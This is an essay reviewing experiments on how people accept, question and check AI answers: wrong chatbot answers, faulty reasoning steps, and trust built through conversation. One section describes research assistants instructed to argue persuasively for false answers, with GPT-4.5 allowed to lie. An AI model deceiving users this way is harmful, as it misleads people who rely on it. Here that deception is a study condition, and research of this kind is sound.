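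Shaw and Nave found that participants followed wrong AI answers about as often with a time limit (72.3%) as without one (74.6%). They still conclude that time pressure increased uncritical acceptance, because they compare acceptances with successful corrections, which became rarer under time pressure. More people also rejected the AI's answer without finding the right one. Time pressure may therefore have harmed people's ability to correct errors more than their willingness to question the AI.

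In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants received $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because the same people received both.

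| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | AI set to be right | AI set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Payment and feedback raised accuracy in all three columns, most of all where people had no AI. Wrong AI answers lowered accuracy by 18.7 points in the paid group and 11.7 in the unpaid group, compared with working alone. Each no-AI baseline rests on one puzzle per participant, so the difference may be noise. Still, there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers by this measure, even though they doubled the rejection rate. The paid group's average accuracy across right and wrong AI answers (63.3%) was no higher than its accuracy without the chatbot.

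### Surrender or offloading

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny. Many psychologists distinguish fast intuition, or System 1, from slow deliberation, or System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3 for reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. When people surrender, their own deliberation never starts, and they adopt the AI's judgement as their own.

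Shaw and Nave contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over a specific task but stays in charge of the reasoning. Someone who multiplies two numbers on a calculator still decides what to multiply and can notice an absurd result. Surrender is close to deference in the strict sense, but the term also implies something about what went on in the person's mind.

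Shaw and Nave classified each case by its outcome, without direct evidence of how participants reasoned. They included only puzzles on which participants had consulted a wrong AI answer. They counted adopting that answer as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it, then answering correctly, as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, participants rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one.

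Acceptance alone can't show whether a participant surrendered to the chatbot or offloaded work to it. One participant may work through the bat-and-ball puzzle, wrongly get 10 cents, and ask the chatbot to confirm that answer. That participant has reasoned badly but hasn't surrendered. Another may deliberately delegate arithmetic to ChatGPT because it seems sensible, yet this counts as surrender whenever the answer is wrong. Someone who solves the puzzle alone and then ignores the chatbot's wrong answer counts as having offloaded, although they delegated nothing.

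The classification also excludes right answers, which are most of what people get from chatbots. Romero (2026), in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, argues that surrender can be mistaken for offloading because the AI is usually right, so people believe they are being careful. This is plausible, but it means neither an observer nor the user could tell the two apart from the results.

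*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to less study time on maths problems and poorer retention of the material, and infers surrender across a whole population from these outcomes. Students who knowingly used AI to finish their homework faster could show the same outcomes.

Researchers could get better evidence by asking people for an answer before they open the chat, timing how long they consider the AI's reply, or asking them afterwards to explain their answer. Shaw and Nave predict that people who surrender will offer shorter justifications, but they report results on acceptance, accuracy and confidence, not on justification length.

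### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to answer every puzzle. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, though they never saw its name. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model was nearly always wrong. The uniform is red and white, but the model's recorded answers were blue, bright yellow, and white with dark blue trim.

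Participants in the first experiment questioned the model live. They declined to answer 6% of the questions, compared with 36% among people without AI. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, people declined to answer 3% of the questions with AI and 44% without it.

The next three experiments varied whether accuracy earned money. In the paid groups, a correct answer earned $0.10, a wrong one lost $0.10, and "I don't know" cost nothing.

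| | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second study, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third study, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third study, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth study, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth study, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across all the unpaid groups, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Some participants must therefore have used the AI on questions they would otherwise have got right, not only on ones they would have left blank. In the unpaid part of the third study, wrong answers rose from about 40% of all questions without AI to 88% with it.

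People in the fourth study automatically saw the AI's answer beside every question, much as search engines now show AI summaries. "I don't know" answers fell about as much as when people had to request the advice. Many participants seem to have copied what they saw. The researchers' marking scheme accepts at least one of the AI's recorded answers (a green turtle), so copying every answer would have scored about 6% on average, close to the unpaid group's 7%.

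Only the second study measured confidence. In the unpaid groups, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. In the paid groups it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it, just under double. According to the paper's abstract, confidence nearly doubled, which fits only the paid groups. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents results from three different comparisons as though they came from one. The fall from 44% to 3% comes from the repeat of the first experiment, the fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% comes from all the unpaid groups together, and the rise in confidence from 30% to 76% comes from the second study alone.

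Payment made participants more careful. In the third study, where every question included a reminder of the payment rule, people requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions when paid and 5.3 when unpaid. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies. In the third study, payment increased such answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. Participants with AI still did badly, giving answers worth an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

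People do not always give AI advice this much weight. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 participants received advice from seven artificial advisers but relied too heavily on their own judgement, so they improved less than they could have. The film questions may have produced the opposite result because few participants were confident in their own answers. Without AI, those participants rated their confidence at only about 30.

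### Whether participants had good reason to expect right answers

The main objection to both sets of experiments is that participants reasonably expected the AI to be accurate, and the experimenters secretly made it inaccurate. People who use chatbots will have found them right about most short factual questions and simple sums. If they rely on that experience in a study, accepting the AI's answers is sensible, and it fails only because the researchers made the AI wrong more often than usual.

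The payment rule in the film studies makes this objection strong. Answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A participant who thought the AI got 75% of film questions right would expect to gain 5 cents from each answer they copied and nothing from "I don't know". Participants with AI reported confidence of about 75, so their willingness to answer was consistent with their beliefs. Those beliefs were badly wrong for these six questions but might have been reasonable for film questions in general. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

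Marcoccia and colleagues reply that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. This doesn't answer the objection, because whether delegating is sensible depends on what people have reason to believe, and participants could not observe the model's accuracy. The researchers also point out that people gave up their own correct answers. But someone who is 30% sure of an answer and thinks the AI is right 75% of the time should switch, and will sometimes lose a correct answer by doing so.

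The effect of payment is better evidence against the objection. Both groups could get the same advice, but paid participants asked for it less and got more questions right. If everyone had believed that the AI was reliable, payment would have given them no reason to consult it less. Some participants therefore seem to have had doubts or knowledge that they used only when money was at stake. Most of the gap remained, though, and small payments can't show how much of it came from misplaced trust and how much from indifference.

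Shaw and Nave accept part of the objection, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy where the AI is statistically better than the person. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about their work, makes the same point about well-defined tasks. Shaw and Nave also argue that their third experiment tests the objection, since people who defer only because they think the AI is accurate should defer less once they see it make mistakes. Participants who received payment and feedback deferred less, but still followed 57.7% of the wrong answers they consulted.

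That test is weak because participants saw so few mistakes. They could use the chatbot on six puzzles, so someone who consulted it on half of them would have read three answers, one or two of them wrong. Those errors are little evidence for a participant to weigh against months or years of ordinary use, and the test doesn't show what effect feedback would have over many conversations.

In the call with The Capitol Forum, Shaw stresses that participants needed only "that little bit of verification" to find out whether the chatbot was right. This reply is stronger for the puzzles than for the film questions. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 takes seconds and exposes the error, so under the cost-benefit rule the check is worthwhile even if an error is fairly unlikely. But the check is this easy only for someone who suspects a trap. People without AI also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so much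 of the failure to check has nothing to do with trusting a chatbot.

Participants could not check the film answers in the same way. Nothing in "bright yellow" shows that it is wrong, and a participant who did not remember the uniform could only look for a picture of it elsewhere. The researchers did not record whether anyone did. Participants who accepted the answer failed less by not examining it than by not saying "I don't know", and even that was a failure only if they had reason to doubt the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses to the same degree. If it does, many of the answers people give instead will be correct.

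Telling participants how often the AI is right on the kind of question they are answering would distinguish these explanations. If people who know that it gets one film question in ten right still copy its answers, their earlier experience with chatbots can't justify doing so. If they go back to saying "I don't know", most of the effect in these experiments came from a reasonable but false expectation that the AI would be right.

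## Finding faulty steps in written reasoning

On harder questions, chatbots usually add written reasoning, the steps a model shows in support of its answer, and readers can check those steps for mistakes. Studies of how well readers do this often merge three tasks: judging that the final answer is wrong, judging that the reasoning is faulty, and locating the faulty step. A reader can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another.

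### One bad step in five

Suppose a village draws its water from a north well and a south well, and each ran dry in 10 of the past 100 summers. A summer with both wells dry would cost the village £50,000. A standby contract for water tankers would prevent that loss and costs £2,000 a year. The village clerk asks a chatbot whether to sign the contract, and it answers in five steps.

1. The north well ran dry in 10 of 100 summers, so its chance of running dry in a given summer is 0.1.
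2. By the same calculation, the south well's chance is also 0.1.
3. The chance that both run dry in the same summer is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
4. The contract would therefore save an average of 0.01 × £50,000 = £500 a year.
5. This is less than £2,000, so the village should not sign.

Multiplying the two chances in step 3 is correct only if the wells run dry independently of each other. Nothing in the question supports that, and a drought that empties one well will probably lower the other. On the figures given, the chance that both run dry could be anything from 0, if they never run dry in the same summer, to 0.1, if they always do. If both ran dry in 8 of the 100 summers, the contract would save an average of £4,000 a year and the village should sign.

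Steps 4 and 5 look sound because each uses the previous figure correctly. A clerk who redoes every calculation, including 0.1 × 0.1, will find no mistake. The wide gap between £500 and £2,000 also makes the conclusion look safe even if the estimates are a little off. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes the same problem in proofs, where one wrong assertion can make the whole argument unsound with no visible sign, because every later step is still locally valid. Such errors often come after a correct opening. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), people graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to hard mathematics problems by that year's leading models. They marked 780 as wrong, and the errors tended to fall in the middle of a solution.

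A farmer who remembers that both wells fail in most droughts can reject the chatbot's answer without reading the steps. Another reader may suspect that the reasoning went too fast but be unable to say where. Locating the error means identifying step 3 as the faulty one. In *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), participants also had to explain why a step was wrong, which they found harder than locating it.

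Faulty reasoning can also lead to the right answer. If both wells had run dry together in only 2 of the 100 summers, the contract would save £1,000 a year on average. The village would be right not to sign, but step 3 would be just as unjustified.

### Kinds of error

Errors differ in what a reader has to do to expose them.

| Kind of error | Example in the well problem | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
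| Miscalculation | "0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1" | Redoing the sum |
| Contradiction | Step 4 assumes that the south well never runs dry | Comparing it with step 2 |
| Fabrication | "The south well draws on a deeper spring" | Comparing it with the question |
| Omission | No mention of whether the wells fail independently | Knowing what the argument needs |

Unlike a miscalculation, contradiction or fabrication, an omission puts nothing wrong on the page, so the reader must already know what should be there. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and AI grading of university-level proofs, a human expert gave half marks to proofs that relied on a network being connected but never stated that it was. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a proof with this gap 0.9 out of 1 and praised its structure.

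The error categories overlap. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) lists unsupported inferences as logical errors and assumptions inserted without support as hallucinations, and step 3 of the well problem could be either.

### Moral verdicts with altered reasoning

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how often readers notice omissions, contradictions and fabrications. They gave a model 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short description, and had it reason step by step to a verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. Each scenario appeared with two verdicts, one matching the label the dataset's annotators chose and one opposing it.

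The researchers left some of the reasoning intact. In the rest, they removed a step that the verdict depended on, made a step contradict an earlier one, or added a detail found in neither the image nor the text. They also varied the tone between hedged ("perhaps"), neutral and confident ("without doubt"). Each of 800 participants saw one example, said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system. Participants did not have to say where the error was.

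| Reasoning | Share reporting an error | With the annotators' verdict | With the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Fabricated detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

At these rates, a reader who finds no error provides little reassurance that no step is missing. If half of all arguments lack a necessary step, the chance that a step is missing is still about 42% after a reader reports no error. If only one argument in ten lacks a step, the chance falls from 10% to about 7%, but nearly four in five reported errors will be false alarms.

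Participants reported more errors when the verdict opposed the annotators' label, whether or not the reasoning had been altered. The difference in error reports between altered and intact reasoning hardly changed. For contradictions, it was 51 percentage points when the verdict matched the annotators' label and 55 when it opposed the label. For omissions, it fell from 27 to 21. Disliking a verdict therefore seems to make people more likely to report an error without making them much better at telling faulty reasoning from sound reasoning.

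It can be reasonable to suspect an argument because of its conclusion, since a false conclusion means at least one premise or step is wrong. But these moral questions have no agreed right answer, and the labels record only what the annotators thought. Someone who reported an error in "intact" reasoning may have had good reason to reject one of its premises.

Participants who agreed more with the verdict tended to trust the system more (a correlation of 0.82) and report fewer errors (−0.29). Those who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as those who had read intact reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7, compared with 1.99 among those who reported the error. Because the researchers varied the verdict, the experiment shows that an unwelcome verdict prompts people to report errors. Noticing an error may also lower agreement, since participants answered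 the question about errors first.

Confident wording reduced the rate of reported errors to 40.5%, from 50.4% with hedged wording, and barely affected agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. However, both rates seem to include the intact reasoning, because detection across the three kinds of altered reasoning averages about 58%, higher than either rate. Part of the drop may therefore be due to fewer false alarms.

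AI models also had trouble detecting omissions. Asked the same question as the human participants, six models, including GPT-5.2, caught 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of fabrications but only 30–68% of omissions. In a separate test, defining the three kinds of error for the model raised its detection of omissions from 31% to 79%, with false alarms unchanged at 20%. Telling it to look for a missing premise raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. The human participants received only the general question, so they too might have found more omissions if told what to look for.

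### Solutions that readers could work out themselves

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked undergraduates to locate errors as well as report them. They recruited 129 students and analysed the results of 125, after excluding four who worked unusually fast or slowly. Each student judged ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, most of them four to seven steps long. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong operator, a faulty unit conversion or a missing step.

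Students saw the solutions in one of four formats. The first was plain text, and the second showed the text one step at a time, with important figures in colour. The third resembled computer code and tracked the value of each variable. The fourth was a diagram that linked each quantity to those it depended on.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
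| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

A student who called every solution wrong without reading any would score 90% in the first column, more than the average in any group. That column also includes the one correct solution, so it differs from the catch rate. Depending on how students judged that solution, the catch rate was between 71% and 82% with plain text and between 84% and 95% with the diagram.

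The location scores are better evidence that students found the errors. Random guessing would pick the right step at most a quarter of the time, but students picked it about two thirds of the time even with plain text. Students judged solutions and located errors more accurately with all three interactive formats than with plain text, but the differences in time were too small to distinguish from chance. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, location and time, which suggests a copying error in at least two of them. The interactive formats also placed a summary of the problem beside the solution, so the gains may not come from interactivity.

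These students could solve the problems themselves, so they could compare their own answer with the model's and, if the two differed, go back to the step where the solutions first differed. Zhou and colleagues argue that checking is a separate skill from solving, much as reviewing code differs from writing it. That may be true, but their experiment can't show how well people check solutions to problems they couldn't have solved. A diagram of the well problem would show the clerk two figures of 0.1 leading to 0.01, but not whether multiplying them was valid.

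### Problems that readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, chose problems too hard for most participants. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

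| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a later explanation arguing for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |

The full reasoning raised the overall acceptance rate from about 57% to 65%, while the catch rate stayed at 46%. According to the paper's abstract, such reasoning increases acceptance whether or not the answer is correct, but in these figures it did so only for correct answers. Readers may have picked up some useful information from the text. With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points mean little, and even the gain on correct answers is uncertain.

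People's ability to solve a problem seems to matter more to their judgement than the reasoning they are shown. People who saw only the answer judged correctly 80% of the time on problems they said they knew how to answer immediately, but only 47% of the time on problems they said they could not solve, which is slightly worse than chance.

In all these experiments, readers had to judge every answer or argument. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), learners could choose whether to report errors. The study used a chatbot that taught introductory statistics, with factual errors planted in its answers. The 177 participants had an online textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting problems, with a small bonus for using it. Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots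 that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who saw errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group that saw none.

Some learners saw no need to check unless the chatbot contradicted what they already knew, and novices know too little for that to happen often. The 15% includes only reported errors, so learners who noticed an error and said nothing count as having missed it. The errors were also false facts, which may be easier or harder to notice than bad inferences. Even so, the scores for locating errors in grade-school problems are probably close to the best readers can do, because those students understood the material and knew their task was to look for errors.

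### Why reasons persuade without exposing errors

A faulty argument in prose can make an answer more convincing without showing any obvious flaw, unlike a wrong route drawn on a maze. Palod and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning resembles an expert's work, so readers infer that the answer must be right. Their participants accepted 87% of the answers whose full reasoning they rated as helpful, and judged 56% of those answers correctly. They accepted 36% of the answers whose reasoning they rated as unhelpful, and judged 67% of those correctly. Participants rated the reasoning after judging the answers, so accepting an answer may have made its reasoning seem more helpful. Explanations can also make people more likely to accept factual answers, whether right or wrong.

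Fluent reasoning can hide uncertainty that a model expressed earlier. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model had to find a baseball player's statistic from the 1977 season. Early in its reasoning, it qualified its figures with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Later steps used the same figures as facts, although the model had found no new evidence. Anyone who read only the last few steps would have had no reason to suspect that the figures were guesses.

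Long reasoning is harder to check. Chen and colleagues collected 13 examples of model reasoning totaling 2,030 sentences, or about 156 each. At ten seconds a sentence, reading one would take 26 minutes. Experienced users told the researchers that long reasoning was repetitive and that they lost track of which conclusion rested on which premise. Models also correct some of their own mistakes along the way, so a reader who finds a wrong step must work out whether the final answer still depends on it.

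Software can narrow the search, but a person still has to judge the results. The researchers' error-detection program found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Many of the false alarms occurred because the program misjudged one step and then treated later steps as wrong too.

Readers who agree with a conclusion lack a common reason to check the reasoning for errors. A clerk who would rather not spend £2,000 has little motive to recheck step 3, while one who wanted the contract might read it several times.

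Readers also fill in missing premises without noticing, as listeners do in ordinary conversation when a speaker leaves something obvious unsaid. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants thought a removed step was too obvious to mention. If the missing premise is true, filling it in does no harm, and the 39% detection rate for omissions may understate how careful readers were. But a clerk who reads that there are two separate wells may assume that they fail independently, and so complete the model's faulty argument.

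### Right answers with invalid steps

A reader who finds a real flaw in an AI's reasoning has not shown that its answer is wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites an analysis of AI solutions to 455 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 reached the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, compared with 0% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, so these rates are little guide to how current ones perform. They do show that a model can often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning when a problem is near the limit of its ability.

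Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often right answers come with invalid reasoning, using artificial word problems in which a program can check every step. They trained small models only on valid reasoning, yet on the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these cases passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. For example, a step might add the number of manatees in a marsh where it should add the number of glands in each manatee. If both numbers are 21, the total is still right, so redoing the sum won't reveal the mistake.

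The researchers also trained a model on lightly scrambled reasoning. It solved 60% of the hardest problems, compared with 58% for the model trained on clean reasoning, although none of its written reasoning was valid. Written steps can therefore help a model reach an answer without forming an argument for it. These models were far smaller than commercial chatbots, so the experiment can't show how often this happens in those systems.

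Readers are also poor at telling which steps in a model's reasoning influenced later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people a model's reasoning on simple mathematics problems and asked them which of four earlier sentences would change a later sentence if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In one case, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, not on the sentence that gave the distance.

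This test is narrow. The question gave the distance, so the model lost no information when the researchers removed the sentence that repeated it. Rewording one sentence also doesn't necessarily change the final answer.

A reader who confirms every premise and step of an argument has good grounds for the answer, even if the model reached it in some other way. How the model reached the answer matters more for predicting what the model will do next. Sound reasoning about one village's wells doesn't guarantee that the model will detect a shared drought in the next village's figures. A clerk who spots the problem in step 3 knows only that the argument fails. To decide about the contract, the clerk must still look up how many summers left both wells dry.

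## Whether people learn a model's reliability by talking to it

Someone who has used a chatbot for months may stop judging each answer separately and rely on a general sense of how often it is right. Conversation could make that sense more accurate, because an incompetent adviser will eventually contradict itself or get something wrong that the user knows well. But a model that can reply to every doubt also has more chances to persuade, which could leave the user with a less accurate sense of its reliability.

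Earlier research gives some support to both expectations. In experiments with human advisers, people have learned who was accurate without seeing the right answers. Someone who knows roughly when the US constitution was written, for example, can tell that an adviser who dates it to 1450 is unreliable. But those advisers gave only estimates or choices, with no arguments. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) studied 306 people who received advice from an AI system, and varied how they could explore its explanations. When the advice was wrong, people who could discuss the explanations with a language model kept their own correct answers less often than people who had a dashboard or no explanations. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

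### Five discussions with an assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested both expectations in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. Many of the correct answers are counterintuitive. For example, if someone in a canoe floating in a swimming pool drops a rock overboard, the water level falls. Participants in the first two experiments got 49% of the questions right, about what they would get by guessing.

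They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first three experiments, the assistant was GPT-4.5, which was allowed to lie and told never to change its answer. The first four discussions gave the assistant a track record. A "helpful" assistant argued for the right answer every time, a "mixed" assistant did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" assistant never did. In the fifth discussion, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

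In the first two experiments, the first four questions were the two each participant had most confidently got right and the two they had most confidently got wrong. The third experiment used a similar mix. The assistant therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, whatever its track record. People often judge an adviser by whether it agrees with what they are sure of, but here agreement gave them no information about the assistant. They also got no feedback, so they could learn about it only from the quality of its arguments.

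| Experiment | People making decisions | Feedback after each discussion | Participant's answer to the fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 123 | Yes | Low confidence, right or wrong |
| Second | 128 | No | Low confidence, right or wrong |
| Third | 420 | For about half of them | Highest confidence, right |
| Fourth | 263 | Yes | High confidence, right or wrong |

### Reliance with and without feedback

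In the first experiment, participants received ground-truth feedback after each discussion. In the fifth discussion, 95% switched to the helpful assistant's answer, 80% to the mixed assistant's and 61% to the unhelpful one's. Only the difference between the helpful and unhelpful assistants was statistically significant on this measure. Participants were very unsure of these answers, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Participants switched to the unhelpful assistant's answer significantly more often than that, even though they knew it had failed four times.

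The second experiment removed the feedback, and the differences disappeared, with rates of 90%, 88% and 89%. A good track record could not raise rates this high by much, so this result alone is weak evidence that people learned nothing.

The third experiment is a better test. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get feedback or no feedback. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched was over-relying on it. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named the supposedly correct answer.

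| Share who switched to the wrong answer | Helpful track record | Unhelpful track record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

In conversations with feedback, the helpful assistant's 46-point advantage (67% against 21%) was statistically significant. Without feedback, its figure was lower than the other assistant's (38% against 48%), but not significantly. Those two groups had only 97 people in total, so the data can't rule out an advantage of roughly 10 percentage points for the helpful assistant. That would still be far smaller than the advantage with feedback, and Jones and colleagues found that feedback significantly increased the effect of the track record.

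The 67% shows a drawback of learning from a track record. These participants had correctly learned that the assistant was usually right, and when it made its first error, most of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Switching was still reasonable, because they had just seen that the assistant was right on all four earlier questions and that their own confident answers were right on only two. Fewer people switched without feedback, but feedback did protect people from the bad assistant.

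Participants seem to have trusted the language model from the start. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first discussion switched to its answer. After the model had established a helpful track record, the figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. Earlier experience with chatbots may explain this initial trust.

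### How fast people learn when they do get feedback

People may need more than five discussions to learn how reliable a model is. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds in which they saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. With an overconfident AI, people were right 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. For one group, the researchers reversed the signal so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group were still at or below 60% accuracy towards the end.

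People also carry their impressions from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks, and people got feedback every time. People who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, their ratings moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability.

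*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67% of the ratings behind that average did not change at all after feedback. An unchanged rating doesn't show that someone learned nothing, because they may have changed their mind too slightly to bother moving the slider.

### What conversation adds to a bare hint

In the third experiment, significantly more people switched to the wrong answer after a conversation (42%) than after a hint (17%). The hint gave no reasons, so people who followed it were probably deferring in the strict sense. Those who switched after a conversation may instead have found the argument convincing.

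With feedback, a helpful track record raised the switching rate for both hints and conversations, and the two increases did not differ significantly on the main measure. Talking to the assistant therefore gave people no clear insight into its reliability beyond what they learned from seeing whether it had been right.

Talking to the assistant did help people judge individual answers. In the first four discussions of the third experiment, among people who had no feedback and disagreed with the assistant, 81% switched to its answer when it argued for the right one and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. On these numbers, people who disagree with an assistant will be right more often after talking to it than if they had kept their own answers, as long as it is right in more than about 37% of the disagreements, or more than 56% with a hint.

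Participants who resisted many of the false arguments kept trusting the assistant that made them. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The design may also have contributed, because an assistant that agrees with you on two of four questions gives you no obvious reason to rate it lower.

### When true arguments have an advantage

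In the fifth discussions of the first two experiments, where people were unsure of their answers, the assistant did not persuade more people when it argued for the truth, though Jones and colleagues had expected it to. They then pooled, from all four experiments, the discussions in which the assistant's track record did not indicate whether it was currently right. Among people who disagreed with a language model, 81% switched when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood, a significant difference.

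The advantage grew with people's initial confidence. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of this came from people who started with the right answer, who were harder to mislead the more confident they were. Someone who knows little about a subject has little to check a false argument against. The advantage almost disappears for people who consult a chatbot because they are unsure.

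The model sometimes conceded when it had to argue for a false answer. One question asked when a jar would be half full if a sourdough starter doubled in size every day and filled the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, but some participants talked to an assistant that had to argue for day 5, and it conceded in 54% of those conversations. Across all the experiments, language models conceded in 8% of conversations where they argued for a falsehood and in only one of 1,467 where they argued for the truth. Without the concessions, the overall advantage of true arguments falls just short of statistical significance, although its link with confidence remains.

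In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for one of two options. Participants chose its option 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. This apparently much larger advantage for right answers partly reflects choices people would have made anyway, since those who took the quiz alone got 70% correct. Compared with that group, true arguments raised accuracy by 12 points and false ones lowered it by 15, so Claude moved people at least as far towards errors as towards the truth.

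Liu's participants did become warier. The share who followed false arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the share who followed true ones did not fall significantly. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude less often afterwards (60.5% compared with 72.6%). There was no such drop among those who faced human persuaders, which makes it less likely that these people knew more and needed Claude less. These results are some evidence that people can learn from errors they catch themselves. The payment may have made Liu's participants more attentive than Jones and colleagues', who earned nothing extra for being right.

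### Language models and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all five discussions, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, a significant difference. These figures include discussions in which the person and the adviser agreed from the start.
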